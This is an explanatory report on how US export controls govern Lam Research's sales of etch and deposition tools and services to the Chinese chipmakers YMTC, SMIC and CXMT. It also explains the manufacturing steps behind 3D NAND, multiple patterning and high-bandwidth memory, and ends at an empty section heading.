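# Lam Research's sales to YMTC, SMIC and CXMT under US trade restrictions

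## What Lam sells and how US rules decide who may buy it

Lam Research, an American company, makes machines for chip factories and has sold them to three of China's most important chipmakers, YMTC, SMIC and CXMT. The US government treats all three as security concerns and limits what American firms may sell them, but the limits differ by company. YMTC and SMIC are on the Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive US goods and technology without a licence. CXMT was still not on the list in late November 2026, although other rules apply to its factories.

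Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest producer of NAND, the flash memory that keeps data without power. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the country's largest foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. It is also China's most advanced producer of logic chips, such as processors. Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Manufacturers also stack DRAM chips to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside an AI processor.

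Lam is based in Fremont, California, and sells equipment for etching, deposition and cleaning. Morningstar's investor profile, *Lam Research Corp*, ranks it first in the world in etch and a clear second in deposition. Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, names Applied Materials as its main rival in deposition, with ASM International and Wonik IPS competing in some techniques. Its main competitors are Applied Materials, Hitachi and Tokyo Electron in etch, and Screen, Semes and Tokyo Electron in wet cleaning. Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and US rules mostly do not restrict its exports from Japan.

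A factory builds chips layer by layer on a wafer, a flat disc of silicon, which can take hundreds of steps. Deposition adds a thin film of insulating or conducting material, in some techniques only a few layers of atoms at a time. Lithography, which Lam does not sell, prints a pattern on the wafer. Etching then selectively removes material, usually with a plasma, leaving the lines, trenches and holes of the circuit. Cleaning removes the residue before the cycle repeats. Modern NAND depends heavily on etching because very deep, narrow holes must be cut through its tall stacks of memory cells. Lam sells its Vantex etchers mainly for this work. Its Syndion etchers cut the vertical channels that connect the chips in an HBM stack, and its SABRE 3D machines fill those channels with metal.

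Lam earns much of its revenue after the customer has the machine. In the quarter that ended on 28 June 2026, it took in $4.25 billion from new systems and $2.47 billion from customer support, which covers servicing, spare parts, upgrades and a line of less advanced equipment called Reliant (Lam Research, 2026). Customer support made up 37 percent of revenue. Parts and servicing alone account for less than that, but they are still a large business, and a factory that relies on Lam tools cannot run for long without them. Export rules that cover parts and engineers can therefore hurt a customer that has already bought all the machines it wants.

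### The tool and the factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls. A factory in China might order one etch tool from Lam, along with spare parts and a service contract.

BIS requires toolmakers such as Lam to get a licence before selling certain equipment to any customer in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which collected sales data from Lam and four other toolmakers, counted more than three dozen kinds of tool in this group, all of which serve only advanced production. Many other machines fall outside this control. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes "advanced node equipment" from a much larger set of "node-agnostic equipment", which can make both older and newer chips. (A node is a label for a generation of chip technology, and smaller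 numbers mean denser chips.) CSIS quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which argued that most etch and deposition tools for 7 nm chips could plausibly work on a 28 nm line as well.

A node-agnostic tool does not need a licence merely because it is going to China. Lam has to find out what the factory makes. In October 2022 BIS introduced an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on a factory's products and not on its owner's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes it as applying to three types of "advanced-node" chip. The thresholds are:

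- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below;
- NAND with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM at roughly 18 nm or below.

The DRAM figure is approximate because BIS uses more than one measure for that kind of memory.

For facilities above these thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers any item under US export jurisdiction that the seller knows will help to develop or produce chips there. A replacement seal for an etcher that Lam installed years ago needs a licence, just as a new etcher does. No standing exception in the export regulations lifts this requirement. The control excludes assembly, testing and packaging, as long as those steps do not alter the chip's technology level.

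Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on whether it "knows" that a factory makes advanced chips. A seller who cannot tell still needs one for production equipment (such as etch tools), materials, software and technology on the US control list, but not for ordinary goods outside it. A false assurance from the customer is harder to deal with. SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of ordering tools for 28 nm production and then using them at 7 nm, and suggested that people inside the toolmakers may have ignored this. That was an analyst's accusation, not an official finding. But in December 2024 BIS told exporters to check every transaction against eight new warning signs, including orders for advanced-node equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips, and CSIS thought this showed that the government gave the accusation some credence.

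When Lam applies for a licence under the end-use control, BIS presumes denial if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, meaning it refuses unless there is a strong reason to agree. It presumes approval for a factory in China whose owner is from the US or certain allied countries. BIS applies a softer, case-by-case standard if a foreign product that does the same job needs no licence under the same control. Lam could argue for this standard because Tokyo Electron sells competing etch tools, but BIS can still refuse.

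The rules also apply to people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) notes that the October 2022 rule covered certain activities of "U.S. persons", a legal term that includes US citizens, permanent residents and companies. Servicing is one example given by the Select Committee, which says US persons need a licence to maintain tools already running in a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. An American engineer at Lam would therefore need a licence to repair an etcher on such a line, even without supplying new parts.

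### The buyer

Even if a factory makes only older chips, Lam must check whether the customer is on the Entity List. A listing can cover every plant a company owns, including those well below the October 2022 thresholds. Lam told investors that the listings of several customers restrict its sales of spare parts as well as equipment. A listing mainly restricts goods, software and technology, because the limits on the work of US staff come from the rules on advanced chips.

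A company on the Entity List can still buy US equipment if BIS grants a license, so the licensing policy attached to each entry can matter more than the listing itself. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 with a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. It considers everything else case by case. CSIS describes BIS's December 2022 restriction on YMTC as "exceptionally broad" and attributes it partly to YMTC's support for Chinese alternatives to American tools.

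Even if a customer is unlisted and its factory uses older technology, BIS can send Lam an is-informed letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for certain sales. The end-use regulation allows this where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" that the buyer will put the goods to a controlled use or pass them to someone who will. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give the notice, which can be oral if a signed version follows within two working days. BIS does not have to publish a rule, so a letter can change what Lam may sell before the rest of the industry knows about it. Lam must obey the general control even if it receives no letter.

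The rules for selling an etch tool that works at many nodes depend on who buys it and what they will make with it. An unlisted company with a 28 nm logic factory can buy the tool, parts and servicing without a licence, unless BIS has required one by letter. Lam needs a licence to sell SMIC the same tool for a 28 nm line, and BIS judges that application on its merits. For a 7 nm SMIC line, the 2020 listing would not by itself create a presumption of denial, because a tool that also works at 28 nm is hardly "uniquely required" for smaller nodes. However, the end-use control has created that presumption since October 2022. The presumption also applies to CXMT, which is not on the Entity List, when the tool is for DRAM beyond the threshold.

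The main weakness of controls that depend on the user is that the machine is physically identical in every case, so a buyer can move it to another building or make more advanced chips with it than US officials expected. The Select Committee therefore wants controls on the whole country. The present system accepts some leakage so that American firms can sell equipment for older chips, and CSIS identifies allowing those sales as one of the system's deliberate aims.

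### Equipment made abroad

US export rules can still apply if Lam builds its etch tool abroad or a Chinese factory buys a foreign one. US law has long covered foreign goods with enough American content, in most cases 25 percent of their value. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with US technology, even if they contain no American components.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) created new versions of this rule for chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS, a tool may fall under US control if it contains even one chip made with US equipment. Practically every modern machine contains such a chip. CSIS notes that the same logic would cover even a Chinese tool full of Chinese chips, although nobody in Washington expects to enforce it against Chinese firms selling inside China. One version of the rule applies to advanced-node tools bound for anywhere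 in China. Another applies to a longer list of equipment for companies whose entry on the Entity List is marked Footnote 5. For those companies, the terms of the listing replace those of the end-use control on advanced chips.

This closes off a possible way for Lam to avoid the restrictions, because a tool that an American company builds in Malaysia now faces much the same obstacles as one built in California. US toolmakers had been expanding their overseas factories, partly, according to CSIS, to keep shipping to China without breaking the letter of the law.

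BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the equipment rule, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Tokyo Electron can therefore ship from Japan under Japanese law, but the US rule would apply if it shipped from Malaysia. The rationale for the exemption is that the exempt governments have equivalent controls of their own. This is roughly true for the most advanced tools, which Japan and the Netherlands also restrict for all of China, but much less true for controls on named companies. The Select Committee found that no ally had matched the US limits on firms that Washington restricts, which cover all tools and services. SMIC may therefore be able to buy a node-agnostic etcher from Tokyo Electron, while Lam would need a licence to sell it a similar one.

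### Subsidiaries of listed companies

An Entity List entry names a particular organisation, and for most of the period in question it did not cover subsidiaries with different names. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to any company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, and to that company's own majority-owned subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then Lam does not need a licence merely because a listed company owns its customer, though it still has to apply the end-use control to the customer's factory.

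Even if the rule returned, it would close only part of the gap. It covers companies owned by a listed parent, but not sister companies whose common owner is unlisted. The Select Committee describes such a case in Shenzhen, where one state-owned investment company owns three chipmakers. BIS listed one of them, Pengxinwei, in December 2022 but did not list the other two, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, until December 2024. The rule also would not affect companies related to CXMT, because CXMT is not on the list.

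### How the rules apply to the three customers

CXMT is not on the Entity List, but the Select Committee's report is unclear about this. In one passage, the report correctly calls CXMT a major exception among makers of advanced chips, most of which are on the list. On the next page, it loosely groups CXMT with companies subject to controls on "restricted entities on the BIS Entity List". The same sentence also mentions end-use controls, which do apply to CXMT, so the report's conclusion that US rules limit CXMT's purchases is sound.

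The committee uses "restricted entity" to mean any company on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that bars certain investments, or on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, as well as those companies' known affiliates. The Section 1260H list limits defence contracts and does not itself restrict exports. Lam can therefore sell to a "restricted entity" without a licence in some cases, as the committee acknowledges.

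The table sets out the two instruments that bear directly on a Lam sale.

| Customer | Entity List | Terms of the listing | Where the end-use control adds a presumption of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Since December 2022 | "Exceptionally broad" restriction, in the words of CSIS | Factories making NAND with 128 layers or more |
| SMIC | Since December 2020 | As set in 2020: presumption of denial for equipment "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below, otherwise case by case | Factories making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below |
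| CXMT | Not listed as of late November 2026 | None | Factories making DRAM at roughly 18 nm or below |

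## YMTC before and after its December 2022 listing

YMTC was already one of Lam's most important customers when the US restrictions began. Lam Research's *Annual Report* (2022) lists it among the company's most significant customers of fiscal years 2020 to 2022, with Kioxia, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. YMTC was the only mainland Chinese company on the list. The list is alphabetical and Lam gave no sales figure for YMTC, so it does not show how YMTC ranked.

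### Why flash memory needs so much etching

A flash memory cell stores data as electric charge trapped in a thin film. For decades manufacturers fitted more cells onto a chip by making each one smaller. When cells became too small to hold their charge reliably, manufacturers began to stack them in layers, a design known as 3D NAND. A chip's capacity now depends largely on its number of layers, which manufacturers add mainly through deposition and etching rather than lithography.

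The factory first deposits alternating films, usually silicon oxide and silicon nitride, with one pair for each layer of cells. A 128-layer chip needs more than 250 films, and any unevenness near the bottom carries up through the stack. An etcher then cuts holes from top to bottom. The holes are roughly 100 nm wide and several thousand nanometres deep, and one chip can have more than a billion of them. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer, so a hole that bends, widens or stops short spoils many cells.

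Deposition tools then line each hole with a charge-storing film and a silicon channel. The factory also cuts long trenches through the stack, dissolves the nitride through them and fills the gaps with tungsten to form the wires that select each layer. Lam sells machines for most of these steps, including the tungsten fill. In the quarter ending in September 2022, NAND makers accounted for 39 percent of Lam's equipment sales and DRAM makers for 13 percent, according to Lam Research's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2022).

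Etching becomes harder as the stack gets taller, because fewer of the ions and reactive gases reach the bottom of the hole and the waste has further to travel out. Many manufacturers therefore build a tall stack in two or more sections, each with its own deep etch. In *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结*, a Chinese brokerage's review of the equipment industry, Zhou and Li (2026) write that NAND is heading beyond 400 layers and that the cost of equipping a given amount of capacity is rising as layers are added. They rank etch and deposition among the three largest categories of spending on wafer-processing equipment.

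YMTC introduced its own NAND design, called Xtacking, in 2018. Besides memory cells, a NAND chip needs control circuits that read and write data and communicate with the rest of the computer. Other manufacturers had usually built these circuits beside or beneath the cells on the same wafer. YMTC makes them on a second wafer, then bonds the two face to face through tiny metal contacts. Because the circuits are not exposed to the heat of making the memory stack, YMTC can use a faster type of transistor. It can also process both wafers at the same time, but it has to pay for the second wafer and align the two very precisely. YMTC still needs Lam's kind of tool with Xtacking, because the memory wafer requires the full stack of films and the deep holes.

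### Lam's withdrawal in October 2022

One of the two steps BIS took against YMTC on 7 October 2022 was the end-use control, which had a threshold of 128 layers for NAND. YMTC had announced a 128-layer chip in 2020 and was selling a 232-layer one by late 2022. Lam told investors that NAND makers were then adding capacity mainly for chips in the 192-layer class. The threshold was therefore well below the leading products, and YMTC could not remain competitive by staying under it.

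The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also placed YMTC on the Unverified List, a register of foreign companies that US officials have been unable to confirm as trustworthy buyers. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes the list's controls as lighter than those of the Entity List. Exporters can't use licence exceptions and must obtain a written statement from the buyer before some shipments. But BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) clarified that a company could be moved to the Entity List for reasons including a foreign government's continued refusal to allow an inspection.

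Lam stopped at once, and its chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors on 19 October that the company had "ceased shipments and support as required". S&P Global (2022), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Lam had removed American engineers from its operations in China and asked its US employees not to serve customers there until further notice.

The halt also applied to unfinished orders. Because of that year's parts shortages, Lam had been shipping some machines incomplete and sending the missing parts later. When an analyst asked whether any restricted customers now had tools they could not finish, Archer would not say, but he confirmed that Lam could send them nothing. Chinese customers, like others, had built up some stock of spare parts during the shortages, though Archer said it was not large. Lam expected to rework the machines it was holding for restricted customers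 and sell them elsewhere.

Archer also said that a factory making both restricted and unrestricted chips would probably count as restricted. If he was right, YMTC could not keep Lam's support for older products while it made newer ones in the same plant. The US government had, however, authorised foreign companies with factories in China to keep receiving equipment and service.

Lam estimated that the restrictions would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023. The estimate covered tools, parts and services for all the restricted Chinese customers, and Lam did not disclose YMTC's share. It included some growth that Lam had expected in 2023 as well as lost existing sales. Lam's revenue in the September quarter was about $5.1 billion, and the estimated loss was 10 to 12 percent of a year's sales at that rate. The headline of TechNode's *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due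 to US chip restrictions* (2022) is wrong because 30 percent was the share of Lam's revenue that came from China, including sales that the new rules did not affect.

The lost business was also unusually profitable. Lam forecast that its gross margin would fall from 46 percent to 44.5 percent in the next quarter, primarily because of the change in its customer mix.

### The Entity List rule

The Biden administration announced YMTC's listing on 15 December 2022, in a rule that also covered 21 companies and institutes in China's AI chip industry (Alper, *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, Reuters, 2022). The rule took effect the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a "risk of diversion" to companies already on the list, including Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2022). BIS did not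 accuse YMTC of a particular transfer. The law allows BIS to list a company that poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has not yet done so.

BIS stated that its reasons for listing YMTC were unrelated to a blocked inspection. It took YMTC off the Unverified List only because it does not keep a company on both lists at once. China was allowing more checks by then, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced the removal of 25 other Chinese companies from the Unverified List at the same time, after officials had verified them. The rule does not mention YMTC's support for Chinese toolmakers, the motive that CSIS suggested.

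After the listing, YMTC's suppliers needed a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction, and BIS would review every application with a presumption of denial. Unlike SMIC's listing, YMTC's had no allowance for older technology, so an application to supply a spare part for a 64-layer line was subject to the same presumption as one for a new etcher for a 232-layer line.

YMTC did not receive the Footnote 4 designation that BIS gave the AI chip companies in the same rule. That designation brought more foreign-made goods under US control through the foreign direct product rule, so non-American suppliers had more freedom to sell to YMTC than to those companies.

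BIS also listed YMTC's Japanese subsidiary and a Chinese company, Hefei Core Storage Electronic, for the same reason and on the same terms.

The listing is hard to reverse. The committee that decides on entries includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one or change the terms of its listing, so any one department can keep YMTC on the list.

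BIS let suppliers complete deliveries that were already on a ship or plane on 16 December. This helped Lam little, because it had stopped serving YMTC's advanced production two months earlier. Accounts that attribute the loss of Lam's tools to the Entity List are therefore mistaken. The December rule extended the restriction to YMTC's older production and to ordinary goods, so YMTC could no longer regain access by making simpler chips.

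### Production without Lam

YMTC still had the machines it bought before October 2022. But plasma wears away the parts inside an etch chamber, and a factory without replacements has to find substitutes, take parts from idle machines or run fewer machines. YMTC asked suppliers to buy machines back.

For new equipment, YMTC turned to Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and Naura. AMEC specialises in plasma etching, and Naura sells etch, deposition and cleaning machines, so between them they compete with most of what Lam offers. Changing supplier is slow because a chipmaker has to run many test wafers before it can trust a new machine with a production step. It then usually keeps that machine for the life of the chip generation. This normally protects Lam from new competitors, but if the US government ever allowed Lam to return to YMTC, Lam would have to displace Chinese tools that already work.

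YMTC has grown despite the restrictions. Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimated its share of world NAND shipments at 16.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, putting it third. AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026), a summary of Japanese trade reporting, also ranks it third by shipments, ahead of Kioxia of Japan, and reports that its technology has reached 267 layers. Kioxia still earns more revenue, which suggests that YMTC receives less for each unit of storage. YMTC is now trying to move from consumer products to the more valuable drives that data centres use.

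Its reported net profit of 33.4 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026 should be treated with some caution, because K Research's *中国存储双子启幕*, an anonymous report from May 2026, put revenue for the same quarter at more than 20 billion yuan. The two figures cannot both be right unless revenue was far above 20 billion yuan.

### Did the restrictions slow YMTC or help Lam's rivals?

The layer counts are the best evidence that the restrictions slowed YMTC. In 2022 it had a 232-layer chip, while most of the industry was investing in the 192-layer class. By 2026 it had reached 267 layers, an increase of about 15 percent in nearly four years, while the industry was moving towards 400. This would be expected if deep etching had become the bottleneck. However, layer count is an imperfect measure because manufacturers can also pack cells more tightly within each layer. YMTC may also have preferred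 to increase output with a design it had already mastered.

The timing of the listing also makes its effect harder to judge. In October 2022, Lam predicted that world spending on chipmaking equipment would fall by more than 20 percent in 2023, with memory responsible for much of the decline. YMTC might have postponed some expansion even with full access to American tools. But its rivals went through the same slump, which alone does not explain why YMTC lost its lead in layer count.

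The other view is that the restrictions mainly created competitors for Lam. Zhou and Li argue that foreign sanctions have strengthened the case for Chinese equipment. They are brokerage analysts who are optimistic about Chinese toolmakers, so they are not neutral, but their argument is plausible. A new etcher improves through use on a working production line, where engineers find faults that would not appear in a laboratory. YMTC had little reason to risk its output on an unproven machine for the most difficult steps while Lam's tools were available, but after October 2022 it had no American alternative.

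Even so, if CSIS is right about the motive for the listing, YMTC was already supporting Chinese suppliers before December 2022, so the restrictions did not start this process. Without them, those suppliers would probably have won the easier steps first and left the deep etch to Lam for longer. The restrictions seem to have slowed YMTC's technical progress and brought forward Chinese competition that was already coming. The size of each effect depends on how much of YMTC's output still comes from Lam machines installed before the cutoff, which shipment figures cannot show.

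The boom in memory prices makes YMTC's success harder to interpret. In another Chinese brokerage report, *AI 驱动存储扩容，设备环节确定性凸显*, Liu and Chen (2025) attribute the upturn to demand from AI and report that NAND and DRAM prices began rising across the board in September 2025. When memory is scarce, customers buy from whoever has stock, and a factory can make money even if its tools are slower or ruin more wafers than Lam's would. High profits in 2026 therefore do not show that Chinese machines have caught up or that the restrictions did no damage. YMTC might have had more to sell at these prices if it had kept its American suppliers.

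The boom does make it easier to pay for replacements. In August 2026 the Shanghai exchange accepted an application from YMTC's parent company to raise 33 billion yuan (about $4.9 billion) for production-line upgrades and research, according to TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026). Acceptance only begins the formal review. If the parent raises the money, YMTC will be able to buy more Chinese tools and tolerate their faults for longer. A fall in memory prices would be a harder test of those tools, because YMTC would have to match its rivals' costs.

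## SMIC, CXMT and the tools behind AI chips and high-bandwidth memory

AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models, depend more on the kinds of chips that SMIC and CXMT make than on YMTC's flash memory, which stores data. An accelerator combines logic chips, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures their logic chips. Huawei long relied on foreign HBM, which CXMT is now trying to replace.

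### Fine patterns from older lithography

By 2023 SMIC was making chips for Huawei at 7 nm or better, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. It made them with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, because the Netherlands does not let ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, sell those to China. In a single exposure, the best DUV machines print lines about 80 nm apart from centre to centre, but some features of a 7 nm chip are only 30 to 40 nm apart.

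Manufacturers close this gap with multiple patterning. In a common version, the factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film over them and etches it back until only the film on the sides of each line remains. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, and etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below. Doing this twice produces four lines from each original line.

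Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and any unevenness in the film becomes an error in circuit spacing. Lam's Striker machines deposit these kinds of films, and its Kiyo machines do much of the etching. The ban on EUV therefore makes SMIC more dependent on the kind of equipment Lam sells.

It also makes production less efficient. The Select Committee says that ASML's NXT:1980i, an older DUV machine, can make 7 nm chips, but apparently with a much lower yield, which is the share of chips that work. The US required a licence for this machine only if it was being sold to certain advanced factories. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, supposedly for factories making older chips.

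### How manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor. The capacitor must hold enough charge to give a clear signal but take up very little area, so manufacturers make it tall and narrow. They deposit a thick layer, etch billions of deep holes in it and line each hole with thin conducting and insulating films. A hole that narrows towards the bottom produces a capacitor that holds less charge, and one that leans may touch its neighbour. Lam sells its Flex etchers for etching these holes, among other uses. All DRAM, including the chips in an HBM stack, needs these capacitors.

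HBM also needs electrical connections that run vertically through the chips. The factory etches thousands of holes, called through-silicon vias, into each chip. The holes are a few micrometres wide and tens of micrometres deep. The factory coats their walls with an insulator and a thin layer of metal, then fills them with copper by electroplating. Lam's Syndion machines etch the holes, and its SABRE 3D machines plate the copper. The factory then grinds the wafer from the back until the copper shows, and bonds eight or more memory chips on top of a base chip. Other companies supply most of the equipment for grinding, bonding and testing.

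Stacking compounds small losses because one bad chip or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers succeeds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, about 66 percent of stacks work (0.95 to the power of 8). At 85 percent per layer, only 27 percent do, so a company that can carry out every step of HBM production may still have to discard most of its stacks.

### SMIC's licences

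The lenient terms of SMIC's 2020 addition to the Entity List left BIS free to approve exports of most tools to the company. The Select Committee obtained licence records from two unnamed toolmakers for sales to SMIC and its affiliates.

| Outcome | One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 196 | 66 |
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
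| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |

BIS approved 56 percent of one supplier's applications to sell to SMIC and 59 percent of another's. Of the applications it either approved or denied, it approved 83 and 89 percent, respectively. SMIC's listing was therefore not a ban in practice, at least for these two suppliers. Lam may or may not have been one of them, since the committee studied five toolmakers and ASML also applies for some US licences.

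The committee did not learn which items BIS had approved. It thought they were "very likely not" advanced equipment and may have been for older chips. The counts also don't measure value, because an application for a few parts counts the same as one for many machines. Companies may not apply for sales they expect BIS to refuse, which would raise the approval rate. Both periods include October 2022, when BIS introduced the presumption of denial for advanced factories, so the totals could hide the effect of that change.

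These approvals could still have helped SMIC make AI chips, because many etch and deposition tools work on both old and new lines. But the committee found that China's advanced logic capacity, most of it at SMIC, had grown only a little since the 2020 listing. If SMIC diverted licensed tools to 7 nm production, it diverted too few to produce rapid growth.

### The December 2024 rules

In December 2024, BIS tightened the terms for several SMIC units and for XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker with close ties to YMTC. Entries marked Footnote 5 also came under the wider version of the foreign direct product rule. The licence counts therefore mostly reflect the earlier, more lenient policy.

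In the same package, BIS restricted sales of HBM to China for the first time. It defined HBM by how much data the memory can transfer per second per square millimetre, and set the threshold low enough to cover every type then in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to memory made abroad. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) names SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, none of them Chinese, as the only identified producers before the rules took effect.

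BIS also added controls on equipment for making HBM. Without these, the ban on imports would have given Chinese companies a protected market and left them free to buy the tools to serve it. But BIS weakened the controls by leaving CXMT, the Chinese company best placed to make HBM, off the Entity List.

### Lam's access to CXMT

The end-use control covers only CXMT's more advanced production, so Lam could keep selling to a CXMT factory that made older DRAM. Lam did not have to wait for BIS to change CXMT's status.

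The Select Committee found that four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT, and that all five, including Lam, sold to Changxin Jidian, a sister company in Beijing with the same ultimate owner. The committee's sales data begin with each toolmaker's 2022 fiscal year, which for Lam started in mid-2021. Lam's sales to the Beijing company could therefore have come before the October 2022 controls, after them, or both, so the finding does not show when Lam resumed any shipments it had stopped.

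The committee says that Changxin Jidian and CXMT support each other's work, but even its broad definition of a "restricted entity" did not cover Changxin Jidian. If BIS listed only CXMT, Lam could still sell Changxin Jidian in Beijing tools for older DRAM. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not prevent this, so BIS would have to list the parent or each company that runs a factory.

### The case for listing CXMT

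In May 2025 four senators, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department to put CXMT on the Entity List. Their letter, published by Senator Schumer's office (2025), cited estimates that CXMT was only three years behind the leaders in HBM. The senators expected it to start producing HBM3, an earlier generation, by early 2026 and the faster HBM3E soon afterwards. They also wanted the foreign direct product rule to apply, so that CXMT could not replace American tools with foreign ones.

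Listing CXMT would have little effect on Lam's sales to its most advanced lines, which already face a presumption of denial. It would mainly affect sales to older lines and sales of ordinary goods. Restricting those sales could still matter, because CXMT can move a machine from an older line to a newer one, and income from older DRAM helps pay for HBM development. But unless the US also ended Japan's exemption, Tokyo Electron could take many of the sales that Lam lost. The senators argued that listings had worked against Huawei, but the Select Committee describes Huawei directing a hidden network of chip factories after the US restricted it.

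By June 2026 US agencies had reportedly approved a listing, but the Commerce Department had not acted on it. On 12 November Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the department to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology (Reuters, *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market*, 2026). Banning its products would go further than an Entity List entry, which restricts what a company can buy from the US but not what it sells there.

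BIS added companies to the Entity List later that month, but CXMT was not one of them. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The other six entries were for companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), and BIS cited a risk that they would divert advanced computing goods.

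### The Pentagon's list and CXMT's lawsuit

The Pentagon has been more willing to act against CXMT. It put the company on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. In February 2026 the government issued a notice removing CXMT but then withdrew the notice, and an updated list of 8 June included the company. This probably explains why news reports disagree. DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) says CXMT "returned" to the list, while Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) says it was kept there after a review. "Kept" seems more accurate because the government withdrew the removal notice.

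CXMT sued the Defense Department in federal court in Washington on 28 August 2026. It argues that its chips follow a standard civilian specification and are not defence hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. This defence is limited because a military can also use standard memory, and a company may have military ties whatever it makes.

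The lawyer Mark Shi, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), thinks the case will test whether broad links to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to justify the label. He also says rulings in cases brought by Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec show that judges are willing to examine the government's evidence.

The outcome will not directly change what Lam may sell, because the Section 1260H list does not restrict exports. A Pentagon defeat might make a later Entity List entry harder to defend politically, but BIS decides those entries under a different law.

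### How many AI chips can China make?

The Select Committee collected three estimates of Ascend production in 2025. The US government believed Huawei was making no more than 200,000 chips domestically. Press reports gave the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful chip at the time. Another analysis put the figure at 800,000, partly because Huawei could draw on a stockpile, and forecast about 300,000 for 2026 if HBM remained scarce.

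The highest and lowest figures may conflict less than they seem, because a chip assembled from stockpiled foreign parts would not count fully as domestic production. The committee describes the stockpile as HBM wafers from a foundry, but foundries make logic chips and HBM comes from memory companies, so the committee may have conflated two stockpiles.

The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the US in 2025. Under the three estimates, Huawei's output would be between about 1.4 and 5.7 percent of that number. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are also two to four times as powerful as Huawei's 910C.

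The 2026 forecast of 300,000 chips depended on Chinese HBM. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing it in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. The forecast is plausible but hard to check, because an undisclosed supplier or a larger stockpile could raise the total.

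The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this "risk production", meaning early manufacturing before a process is fully proven, and suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. The senators were therefore roughly right about the technology but too early if they expected large volumes in 2026.

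EconoTimes reports that CXMT sent HBM3E samples to two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, in October 2026. It puts CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent and SK hynix's at roughly 70 percent, but gives no source for either figure. If these are yields for finished eight-layer stacks, they imply a success rate per layer of about 84 percent at CXMT and 96 percent at SK hynix.

### Lithography, etching or yield?

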